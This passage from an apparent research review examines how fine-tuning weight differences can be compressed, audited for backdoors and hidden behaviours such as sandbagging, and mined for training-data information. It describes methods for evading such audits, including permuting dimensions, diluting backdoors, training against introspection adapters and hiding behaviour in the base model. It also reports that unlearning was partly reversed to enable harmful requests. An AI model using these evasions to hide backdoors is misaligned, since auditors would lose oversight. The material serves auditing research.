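D-QRELO, Li and colleagues' own method, recovers most of the loss. It rounds the residual to one bit, then keeps the strongest directions of the rounding error. The file is an eighth of the original size, twice as large as BitDelta's. OpenMath2 scored 84.84% with it, and the Qwen3 reasoning model scored 42.33% on the AIME. A large residual is therefore harder to compress but still compressible. A developer could deliberately choose a crude method, and no later technique could recover the discarded information from the file. They would still have to check that the crude version of their own model performs badly.

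### Updates that are already sparse

Dropping entries makes a residual sparse, but some residuals are already sparse because many stored weights are identical before and after training. A file that lists only the changed weights is then much smaller than the model, but it is still an exact residual, so anyone with the base model can use it to recover the full fine-tuned model.

The most striking examples of sparse updates come from reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found them with all seven algorithms and all ten language models they examined. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the unchanged weights were not confined to a few layers. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork of the model.

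*The Path Not Taken* (2025) disputes how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than a fixed amount, but the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight, so one tolerance can't suit all weights. A recount that accounted for this found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its range is much wider and starts far lower than in the original figures.

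Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bf16 can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 away, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and with common optimisers a single step moves a weight by roughly that much. Changing the stored value would therefore take about 60 steps in the same direction.

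Training software usually keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. *AuroraRL* (2026) compared the two copies across single training steps. Of the weights that had changed in the 32-bit copy, only 1.27% differed between successive bf16 checkpoints. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) treats the effect as a defect that slows learning, and corrects it by rounding up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average. According to the paper that gives the 1/256 threshold, earlier work found that training purely in 32 bits eliminates the sparsity.

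Rounding alone would produce some overlap between runs, so the overlap does not by itself establish a real subnetwork. The gaps between representable values are wider around large weights, so these weights would tend to stay fixed in every run. Learning rate and number format probably explain most of the sparsity, though the overlap may not be entirely an artefact.

Supervised fine-tunes can look sparse too if their updates are small. In *TopoTuner*, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on film reviews changed 8% of the weights, while LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, changed 18%. The study's own method, which froze most of the network in advance, changed 1.15% of the same model's weights on another sentiment task and reached 95.99% accuracy, compared with 95.76% for full fine-tuning. One can therefore infer little about how much a model learned from a claim that "only 1% of the weights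 changed", even if a cryptographic proof backs it.

Rank can be misread in a similar way. Altaf counted the singular values above a hundredth of the largest, and the counts for his main fine-tunes were only 2–5% below those for random matrices of the same shape. The stable rank of the same updates, which is the squared norm of the whole matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value, was 78–94% below that of the random matrices. A developer who reports either figure should also give the value for a random matrix of the same shape. Rounding can also inflate the count. In the weight difference from the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the entries were exactly zero, and only 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding error alone could produce.

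### A test of whether a release withholds the model

A better test than the share of the residual removed is to add the released part to the base and see how much of the fine-tune's improvement comes back. Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, use a measure of this kind to judge merged models. Adapted to disclosure, it is:

```
                score(base + released part) − score(base)
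gain kept  =   ───────────────────────────────────────────
                score(full fine-tune) − score(base)
```

A value of 100% means that the outsider has the full fine-tune as far as this task goes, and 0% means that the release adds nothing to the base. Liu and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' scores give these values:

| Fine-tune and test | Released part | Base | Base + release | Full | Gain kept |
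|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | BitDelta | 38.96 | 44.95 | 45.32 | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | BitDelta | 13.57 | 20.24 | 22.74 | 73% |
| OpenMath2, GSM8K | BitDelta | 5.45 | 39.19 | 88.93 | 40% |
| OpenMath2, GSM8K | D-QRELO | 5.45 | 84.84 | 88.93 | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | A random eighth of the entries | 58.74 | 60.09 | 74.13 | 9% |

The last row shows why the formula has to include the base model's score. The compressed model keeps 81% of the full fine-tune's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but the base model alone scores nearly as high as the compressed model.

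The choice of task also matters. Khan and colleagues don't calculate a share when the fine-tune's own gain is close to zero, because dividing by such a small number gives unreliable results. The base model and the fine-tune also need comparable prompts. A developer should test several tasks, including whichever skill was expensive to train, and report the uncertainty. On a 106-question test, one of Khan and colleagues' estimates was 44%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 80%.

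The tester should also try to repair the release, as a competitor would. If the developer drops 90% of the entries at random without rescaling the rest, anyone can multiply the remaining entries by ten to compensate. Scaling a residual down can also help. When Altaf shrank the whole Qwen3-0.6B update by about a quarter, single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. An outsider who can query the fine-tuned model might tune one scale per matrix, as Liu and colleagues did, if the service returns detailed enough outputs. Someone with suitable data could train the partial model further, so the tester should compare the result with the plain base trained on the same data.

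Repeated lossy releases of the same residual can reveal entries that each one left out. If a developer publishes an independently chosen random tenth of the entries ten times, outsiders will have about 65% of them. Using the same random selection each time avoids this.

When the base model is public, publishing a lossy weight difference that keeps most of the gain from fine-tuning releases most of the fine-tune. A version that keeps none of the gain is safer to publish, but an auditor can't use it to reproduce the model's behavior. It may still help with simple checks. For example, a random 1% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix contains about 168,000 values, enough to estimate the norm of an ordinary weight difference to well within 1%.

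### Releasing some layers, the positions or the norms

Khan and colleagues tested partial releases by layer, using a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions. They trained a general fine-tune and, separately, five specialists from one released checkpoint. Four of the specialists were measurably better than the general fine-tune at one skill each. The researchers copied only part of each of these four specialists' weights into the general fine-tune. The table gives the percentage of the skill gain that was kept.

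| Skill | Output layers only | Top 7 encoder layers | Lower half of encoder | Upper half of encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with renamed options | 0 | 5 | 78 | 72 |
| Sorting personnel requests | 0 | 0 | 100 | 17 |
| Ignoring planted instructions | 0 | 0 | 44 | 22 |
| Reading long, padded texts | −1 | −1 | 98 | 19 |

The output layers contained about half of the squared change and none of the skill. The lower half of the encoder, together with the model's input embeddings, contained less than half of the squared change and nearly all of two skills. For renamed options, either half of the encoder recovered more than 70% of the gain, so a developer who published only one half would still have disclosed most of the gain. These results show that a developer can't tell which layers are safe to publish from the size of the change. The results come from one small model, and larger ones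 may distribute skills differently.

Khan and colleagues also estimate how much of a specialist's change is specific to its skill. They retrained two of the specialists with different random seeds and compared the directions of the changes. Repeated runs of the same recipe shared only about 3% of the squared change, and the rest was noise from training. This is another reason why the size of a withheld part is a poor measure of its value.

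Publishing only the positions of the changed weights gives an outsider no values to add to the base model, so at first they recover none of the gain from fine-tuning. The positions might help them decide which weights to train, but they would still need the data. Publishing the signs as well is dangerous because BitDelta works with only signs and one scale per matrix, and an outsider could search for reasonable scales. After very light training in bf16, the positions may reveal even more, because many of the changed weights will have moved by exactly one gap between adjacent bf16 values. The base weights give the size of that gap, so adding the signs would reveal the exact new values of those weights.

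Publishing only the norms of the weight changes protects the model much better. Altaf tested random updates with the same norm as the real one in every matrix, and they ruined Qwen3-0.6B's mathematical ability. Even with an update that kept all of the real singular values but randomized the directions, the base model scored only 5.8% on GSM8K. An outsider therefore can't rebuild the fine-tuned model from the norms, or even from all of the singular values.

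A reviewer also learns very little from norms. Altaf trained one model on real human-preference-style data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and another on the same data with the two answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new examples, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, while the second stayed at chance (51%). Their updates had the same overall norm, 1.37, and almost the same stable rank.

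## Reading new behaviour from a weight difference

Two updates of the same size can have very different effects on a model, so a reviewer has to look at the directions in which the weights moved to learn what a fine-tune does. Researchers have analysed residuals directly, trained fine-tuned models to describe their own changes, and trained separate networks to classify adapters. Much of this work requires the base model as well as the residual, so an outsider who has only the residual of a closed base cannot use it.

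### Singular vectors

In symbols, the singular value decomposition of a residual is:

```
Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …
```

In each term, v is an input direction and u an output direction, both of length 1, and the singular value σ is the strength of the link between them. When a layer receives an activation a (the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the network), fine-tuning changes the layer's output by Δa. The first term contributes σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ to this change, so the size of its contribution is proportional to the size of a's component along v₁.

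The residual in the opening example, with 0.1 and 0.2 in its first column and zeros in its second, has a single term with strength 0.22, input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.45, 0.89). The input (3, 7) changes the output by (0.3, 0.6), but (0, 7) has no effect because it is perpendicular to the input direction. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image generators. An adapter has no effect on inputs perpendicular to all its input directions, so the strongest of these directions indicate what the adapter responds to.

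*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a reason to expect new behaviours among the residual's strongest terms. If training passes the same activation v through a layer at every step, each step of gradient descent changes the layer's weights by some column vector times vᵀ. These changes add up to a residual of the same form, with rank 1 and input direction v. Real training data vary, so each direction blends many examples, but a pattern that recurs throughout the data may still leave a strong direction of its own.

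Their method, WeightWatch, turns this idea into a monitor:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the layer's output, subtract the base version of each, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations (1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular).
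3. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range for some direction, and widen the range to include it.

The third step keeps false alarms rare. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new minimum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual input often sets a new minimum or maximum on several directions at once.

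The main test used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Another test used models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and the monitor had to flag questions about the removed topic. The table gives percentages, with false positives measured on ordinary conversations.

| Fine-tune | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
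|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of backdoor | 97–100 | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| LoRA, backdoor with several alternative triggers | 27 | 67 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of backdoor | 93–100 | 93–100 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned preferences | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 86 | 91 | 1.79 |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 34 | 36 | 0.74 |
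| Unlearning of harmful content ("circuit breaker") | 89 | 95 | 0.90 |

The 93–100% range for backdoors in the paper's introduction leaves out the result in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that result on the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already covered them. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged from the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the failure.

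The same directions can also be used to partly reverse the training. By removing the part of each activation that lay along them, the researchers recovered 77% of one model's original score on hazardous biology and 39% on hacking. With the circuit-breaker model, this step and a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. An attacker who has the base model gains little from this, since the base never went through the unlearning. The risk is greater from someone who can run the fine-tuned model and has the directions but not the base model.

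Anyone who has a residual can compute its singular vectors, but WeightWatch also needs activations, so the user has to run the complete fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned weights alone aren't a good substitute for the residual. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed those weights without subtracting the base, they caught every backdoored prompt for two of the five models trained on poisoned preferences, but only 7% for another, a lower rate than the 10% of ordinary inputs they flagged by mistake.

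### Searching for behaviours without a list of suspects

A monitor flags unusual inputs but doesn't explain the behaviour behind them. For an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what they had in common.

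Twenty-six summaries for Qwen mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would suit the answer. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although the developers had not advertised this as a training goal.

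OLMo's training data is public, which allowed a further check. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples but accounted for three directions, while political content made up 1.7–3.7% and accounted for none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Whatever the reason, a reviewer can't treat a missing direction as evidence that a topic was absent from the data. The search also depends on the conversations it uses, so if none of the million contains a backdoor's trigger, no summary will mention the backdoor.

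### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a more general task, WeightDiffQA. Given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a plain-language question about how they differ, the task is to answer correctly in plain language. Finding out what an unfamiliar fine-tune does is hard, but researchers can easily fine-tune a model to do something known, so they can produce as many solved examples as their resources allow.

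To make one, they choose an answer, such as "Harry Potter", to the question "What topic have you been trained on?". They instruct a language model to behave like a Harry Potter fan, collect its responses to a set of prompts, and fine-tune M on these responses, leaving out the instruction. This gives a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ.

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a single LoRA adapter A on many such examples. The researchers attach A to each fine-tuned model in turn and adjust only A, so that the combined model becomes more likely to produce the correct answer:

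```
loss(A) = average over i of  −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, model Mᵢ with A attached)
```

The fine-tuned models stay fixed. If the examples are varied enough, A should also work on a fine-tune that it never met in training.

In the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 residuals, each with its own hidden topic. A model with one of these residuals brought up the topic, for example the NBA, only if the message opened with a trigger such as "Your SEP code is 432". They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the residuals and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 to 5. The comparison methods queried the fine-tuned model without the trigger and had another language model guess the topic from the responses.

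| Trigger in the tested residuals | One direct question | 20 ordinary questions | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP code, as in training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start of the message | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character at a random position | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

DIT did about as well as asking 20 questions that included the trigger, which a real auditor would not know. The last two rows show that the adapter had not just learned to recognise SEP codes. It also worked on higher-rank residuals. On full-parameter fine-tunes, it did well for Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B.

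The adapter could not reveal the trigger itself. A version trained to report the three-digit code failed on all 100 test residuals for each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, much as someone reading a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy can see what happens after a correct entry but not the password.

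DIT also failed to transfer between tasks. For Qwen3-4B, a second adapter scored 4.22 at giving the headline behind the invented news stories a model had been fine-tuned on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on this task, compared with 1.00 for asking the plain model directly. The news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, compared with 1.21 for asking directly.

A DIT adapter runs on top of the fine-tuned model, so the outsider needs both the base and the residual to use one. Building the adapter also requires thousands of fine-tunes of the same base.

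### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tackled the lack of transfer with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a more varied training set. They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including harmful role-play, backdoors and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). They also added a round of preference training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

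The researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or covert loyalty to a country. The models had also been trained to deny these behaviours when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Neither measure penalises wrong guesses made alongside a right one.

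The adapter also partly exposed an attack in which harmless-looking or encrypted training data teach a model to answer encrypted harmful requests. It revealed the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, with five guesses per attempt, but never revealed the encryption. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of flaws in the scoring system used to train it. The adapter revealed 16 of that model's 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but not the goal that connected them.

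Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate. The adapter tends to describe behaviours from the training set even when a model has none of them. For two models that another team had trained to sandbag, 33.0% of answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers for models that didn't sandbag. Such an answer is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for a sandbagging model. If an auditor initially thinks that 10% of models sandbag, one such answer raises the probability for that model to only about 19%. Repeated questioning gives a better estimate of how often such answers occur for one model, but two sandbagging models are too few to show how much that rate varies between models.

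The mix of training examples also affects the reports. Adding fine-tunes with benign role-play to the training set lowered the share of correct descriptions on harmful AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. A developer that trains the adapter for an audit of its own model could therefore produce reassuring reports just by choosing benign examples. An independent auditor should train the adapter, or at least choose the examples.

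Both projects implanted the behaviours they later tried to detect, but a developer's worst problem may be an accidental side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, most of them made for ordinary purposes. They scored each fine-tune and its base model from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests, using 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. The difference between the two models' average scores in each category served as the correct answer, for example that a customer-service model had become more compliant with harmful requests about hacking.

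Their adapter receives the base weights' output and the residual's contribution as two separate inputs at every layer, so it needs both parts. A standard introspection adapter receives only the layer's input. The new design generally classified the changes better, including for fine-tunes and safety categories absent from its training. But when the researchers traced the final judgement through the network, they found that the base weights in the late layers contributed most. The answers may therefore rely partly on what the base model tends to say about a topic, although the new design used the residual more than the standard one did.

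### Turning an adapter into a document

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from an adapter with and without running it. Developers sometimes convert skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks such as reviewing code, into LoRA adapters to avoid including the text in every prompt. The researchers tried to reconstruct each document from its adapter and counted how many of the key instructions reappeared. They repeated each test with an adapter for a different skill.

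| Method | Runs the adapter | Instructions recovered (%) | With the wrong adapter (%) | Text the original doesn't support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the most similar known document | No | 26.9 | n/a | 66 |
| Write from keywords and retrieved lines | No | 22.3 | 1.6 | 54 |
| Learned map from weights to text | No | 22.7 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Adapted model writes the document | Yes | 38.7 | 1.5 | 39 |
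| The same, with keywords and retrieved lines | Yes | 43.7 | 1.3 | 39 |

The learned map produced equally good documents from the right adapter and the wrong one, so it was writing a generic skill document without using the weights. The researchers estimate that it conveyed about one bit of information per 1,000 words or word fragments, whereas identifying one of their 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. Without the wrong-adapter test, the 22.7% result would have looked like a modest success.

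The weights still contained readable information. A separate encoder matched all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates. The keywords came from the strongest output directions, after subtracting what all the adapters had in common. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in other documents. This method doesn't run the model, but it uses the base model's output embedding, the matrix that turns activations into word scores. An outsider with only the residual of a closed base model would not have that matrix.

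Recovery was far worse for adapters trained on behaviour alone. For 41 public skills, Swadha and colleagues trained some adapters to recite the document and others to answer as a model does with the document in its prompt. The two writers that run the model recovered 80–93% of the written instructions from the reciting adapters but 1–2% from the others, although attaching one of those others to the base model provided about half of the document's benefit on test tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to the second case, because the training data rarely include a description of the intended behaviour. An agent that compared the outputs of the base and adapted models did better with adapters trained on behaviour. It stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions with two adapters that had arbitrary hidden rules.

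### Encoders that read adapters without the base

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network can learn from adapter files alone. The first problem is that many different files can store the same residual. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged, as does replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A for any invertible matrix G. A network trained on the raw files may learn to recognise these arbitrary differences in storage.

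W2T (short for weight-to-token) therefore converts every adapter to its singular value decomposition, which depends only on the product. It doesn't have to multiply out the full matrix:

1. Write B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is a small square matrix.
2. Decompose the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, which for a rank-8 adapter is only 8 × 8.
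3. Multiply the resulting directions by Q₁ and Q₂ to get the output and input directions of the full residual.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, the number of operations is on the order of 0.5 million instead of 134 million. W2T then turns each triple of output direction, input direction and strength into a token. A transformer combines the tokens within each matrix, then across the network, to produce one summary of the adapter.

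The researchers trained W2T on collections of adapters with known properties and tested it on held-out adapters. For adapters that teach an image generator to draw faces, W2T predicted facial attributes of the training pictures. It ranked an adapter with a given attribute above one without it 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 74% for bird species traits and only 61% for the emotions in a text dataset.

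Predicting performance worked much better. W2T estimated how accurately adapters of Llama-3.2-3B answered a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99 with the measured scores. These adapters all came from one collection, so the result doesn't show that W2T could score an adapter made differently. In a search for adapters trained on the same task, W2T did best on average, but on GSM8K it scored 25 out of 100, while a plain comparison of the raw weights scored 33.

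W2T needs only the residual to read an adapter, but training it requires many labelled adapters. In Han and colleagues' experiments, all the adapters in a collection came from the same base model. An outsider can't make such a collection for a closed base model. If a company published hundreds of documented adapters for its closed model, anyone could train W2T on them and use it to estimate the purpose and quality of the company's undocumented adapters for that model.

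### Evading a reading

If the base is public and the residual is exact, a developer can remove a behaviour from the file only by also removing it from the model the file produces. But they can make the behaviour harder to find. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method doesn't withstand a deliberate opponent. Their example is a developer who reorders a network's internal dimensions consistently from layer to layer, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Subtracting the base then compares unrelated weights, so the singular vectors of the difference are meaningless.

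The size of the residual would reveal this. For weights scattered evenly around zero, the norm of the difference would be about 1.4 times the norm of the base, far more than for the base and instruct pairs that Altaf measured. Qwen's specialist models also had large residuals, so a large norm doesn't prove evasion, but it would justify asking the developer for an explanation or trying again to match the dimensions to those of the base.

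A developer could hide a backdoor more subtly by adding a lot of harmless training. WeightWatch keeps only 20 of the thousands of directions in each matrix, and the extra training could push the backdoor's direction out of those 20. The auditor could monitor more directions, but the limit on false positives would rise in proportion.

Developers could also train against the reader. The introspection adapter worked on most of the AuditBench models, even though they had been trained to deny their behaviour under direct questioning, but that training didn't target the adapter itself. Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, so a developer could attach one during fine-tuning and penalise every correct description. An auditor can counter this by training a new adapter after the developer has finalised the weights, and keeping it private. This takes considerable work, because the auditor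 has to build hundreds of fine-tunes for each base model.

The simplest evasion may be to train a behaviour, such as a backdoor, into a model and then call that model the base, so that the residual doesn't contain it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of this with two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour entered through fine-tuning, their adapter produced a description of it in 22–26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the base on which they trained the adapter, the rate fell to 8–10%. This evasion is most practical with a closed base, which outsiders can't examine or compare with an earlier release.

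### The cost of a false description

Outsiders can use the residual to check part of a developer's written description. Swadha and colleagues used their keywords to score how well a document fits an adapter. On 537 new adapters, the correct document outscored the most similar wrong one about 90% of the time. This check would often catch a developer who described a coding adapter as a translation adapter. But it tests the overall skill and not the individual instructions, so it would miss a developer who described a shopping assistant accurately except for omitting an instruction to favour the developer's own products.

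Omissions like this are probably the most harmful kind of false description. A customer who accepts one will skip the tests that might have found the problem, and may use the model for the task that the hidden behaviour affects. A false accusation is easier to correct. If an introspection adapter's output describes sabotage, someone with the base and the residual can set up the relevant situation and see whether the model does it. This mainly takes reviewers' time, but the amount can grow quickly. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a monitor on a service with a million prompts a day would flag 5,000 harmless ones daily. Reviewers should run these checks before making an accusation public, because even the best writers in Swadha and colleagues' main test produced documents in which 39% of the content had no basis in the original.

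A reading that finds nothing is much harder to check, because it gives the reviewer no behaviour to test. Its value depends on how often the same method finds behaviours known to be there, and for some kinds of fine-tune that rate is close to zero. If the base model is closed, reviewers can't confirm even a positive reading until the developer lets someone run the model.

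## What a weight difference reveals about the training data

Fine-tuning computes the weight difference from the training examples, so the difference can reveal something about them. Developers may have good reason to keep the examples private, since they may contain medical notes or customer emails, or be the most expensive part of the project. Auditors can use the same methods as attackers to extract this information, for instance to check the summaries of training data that some laws require.

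The table lists what outsiders might learn, from the coarsest leak to the finest, and what they need in each case.

| What leaks | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Subject of the data | Either the adapter or the model's answers to some prompts, plus other fine-tunes of the same base with known subjects |
| Number of examples | The adapter, or just its norms, plus comparison adapters for the same base with known dataset sizes |
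| Approximate content | The base, the residual and a large collection of public text |
| Whether one example was in the data | The example itself, and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and preferably the base give to its words |
| Exact text of a record | The ability to send prompts and read answers, and usually the opening words of the record |

### The subject of the data

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tests whether a classifier can tell what kind of data an adapter was trained on. Rane trained 36 rank-16 adapters for one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. The classifier always had to name the domain of a dataset it had never seen, so it could not succeed by recognising a familiar one.

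Rane compared three kinds of evidence. One classifier received 48 statistics about the adapter's weights, such as norms and singular values. Another received statistics about the model's activations on 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. A third received features of the model's answers to those prompts. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Evidence | Correct, out of 36 | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
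|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 15 | 41.7 | 19–64 |
| Activations | 22 | 61.1 | 42–81 |
| Outputs | 23 | 63.9 | 42–86 |

Rane had predicted the opposite order before running the experiment. The intervals are wide because there are only 18 datasets, and the result for weight statistics is not clearly better than guessing. That result is also weak evidence of how much the weights contain, because the 48 statistics leave out the directions of the singular vectors, which W2T, for example, uses. Anyone who has the base model and the adapter can also compute the activations and outputs.

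The output classifier was just as accurate using only the generated text, without token probabilities. A developer therefore can't hide the domain by withholding the residual if the public can query the model.

The weight statistics were much more reliable for identifying a dataset than for identifying its domain. Given one adapter for each of the 18 datasets, a classifier matched all the remaining adapters to the right dataset. It still made no errors when Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a new sample. An outsider who suspects that a developer used a particular public dataset could fine-tune the same base model on it and compare the adapters.

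That comparison probably requires a similar training recipe. When Rane gave the domain classifier five rank-64 adapters, it labelled all of them medical, because the norms and singular values change with the rank. The adapter file shows the rank but not the learning rate or the number of training steps.

### The number of examples

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures someone had used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adapters trained on fewer pictures had larger norms. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which happens faster when the model trains repeatedly on the same few pictures.

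DSiRe compares the singular values of each layer with those of adapters whose dataset size is known. It takes the size of the closest match as that layer's prediction, and the most common prediction across layers is the final estimate. The simpler method in the table does the same but uses one norm per layer instead of the singular values.

| Possible numbers of pictures | Accuracy with norms (%) | Accuracy with singular values (%) |
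|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 86.5 | 91.9 |

Accuracy is higher for the larger datasets partly because the sizes DSiRe chooses between are further apart. Choosing between 500 and 1,000 pictures is easier than estimating an unknown number, so these results don't show that DSiRe could distinguish 600 pictures from 700. DSiRe needs few comparison adapters. In the middle range, adapters trained on pictures of a single subject were enough for about 80% accuracy.

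The same rule may not hold for language models. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, more training examples gave a larger residual rather than a smaller one. The results probably differ because Salama and colleagues kept the other training settings fixed, while a developer with more text usually trains for more steps. An outsider who didn't know the training settings could get the direction of the relationship wrong.

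Both experiments matter for developers who publish only norms, because someone can infer the size of the dataset from each layer's norm. The norms and singular values together may also be enough to identify the dataset if it is public.

### Approximate content

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for text that could replace the private training data. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for documents that would have changed the base model in the same way the private data did.

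The search relies on how training works. For each example, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in weight space that increases the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If a developer took just one step from W0, with learning rate η and a batch of examples B, the residual would be:

```
Δ = −η · Σ ∇ℓ(x; W0)     summed over the examples x in B
```

The residual would then simply be the sum of the pushes from the individual examples. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change as the weights move. But if the weights don't move far, the pushes at the start should still point roughly along Δ. A public document that pushes W0 in that direction is therefore a good candidate:

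```
score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; W0) · Δ
```

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Use the fine-tuned model to label every document in the public collection, for example with a news category. Without labels there is no loss, and so no gradient.
2. Compute each document's gradient for the last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
3. Choose documents one at a time, so that their combined push points along Δ.
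4. Train a model on the chosen documents.

The third step is needed because the documents with the highest scores tend to resemble each other. Suppose that a model has two weights, that Δ points in the direction (1, 1), and that three documents push the weights as follows:

```
                     push       score
A, a sports report   (5, 2)       7
B, a sports report   (5, 1)       6
C, a business report (1, 4)       5
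```

A and B have the two highest scores, but their pushes add up to (10, 3), which mostly changes the first weight. A and C add up to (6, 6), which is exactly the direction of Δ. A greedy search that starts with A and then looks for the best one to pair with it would choose C.

The paper's formula doesn't quite capture this, because it maximises a plain sum of scores, and A and B would have the highest total. Choosing one document at a time can help only if the method compares directions, for example by cosine similarity. The large difference between the two approaches in the experiments suggests that the researchers' code does something like this.

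Gradients at W0 describe only the start of training. A developer could also compute them at checkpoints saved during training, but an outsider has only W0 and W1. Morris and colleagues therefore create artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the two, such as W0 + ½Δ. At each one, they recompute the gradients and check how well training on the documents would move the weights the rest of the way to W1. The best documents are those that do this well on average. The real path of training may curve, so the artificial checkpoints only approximate it.

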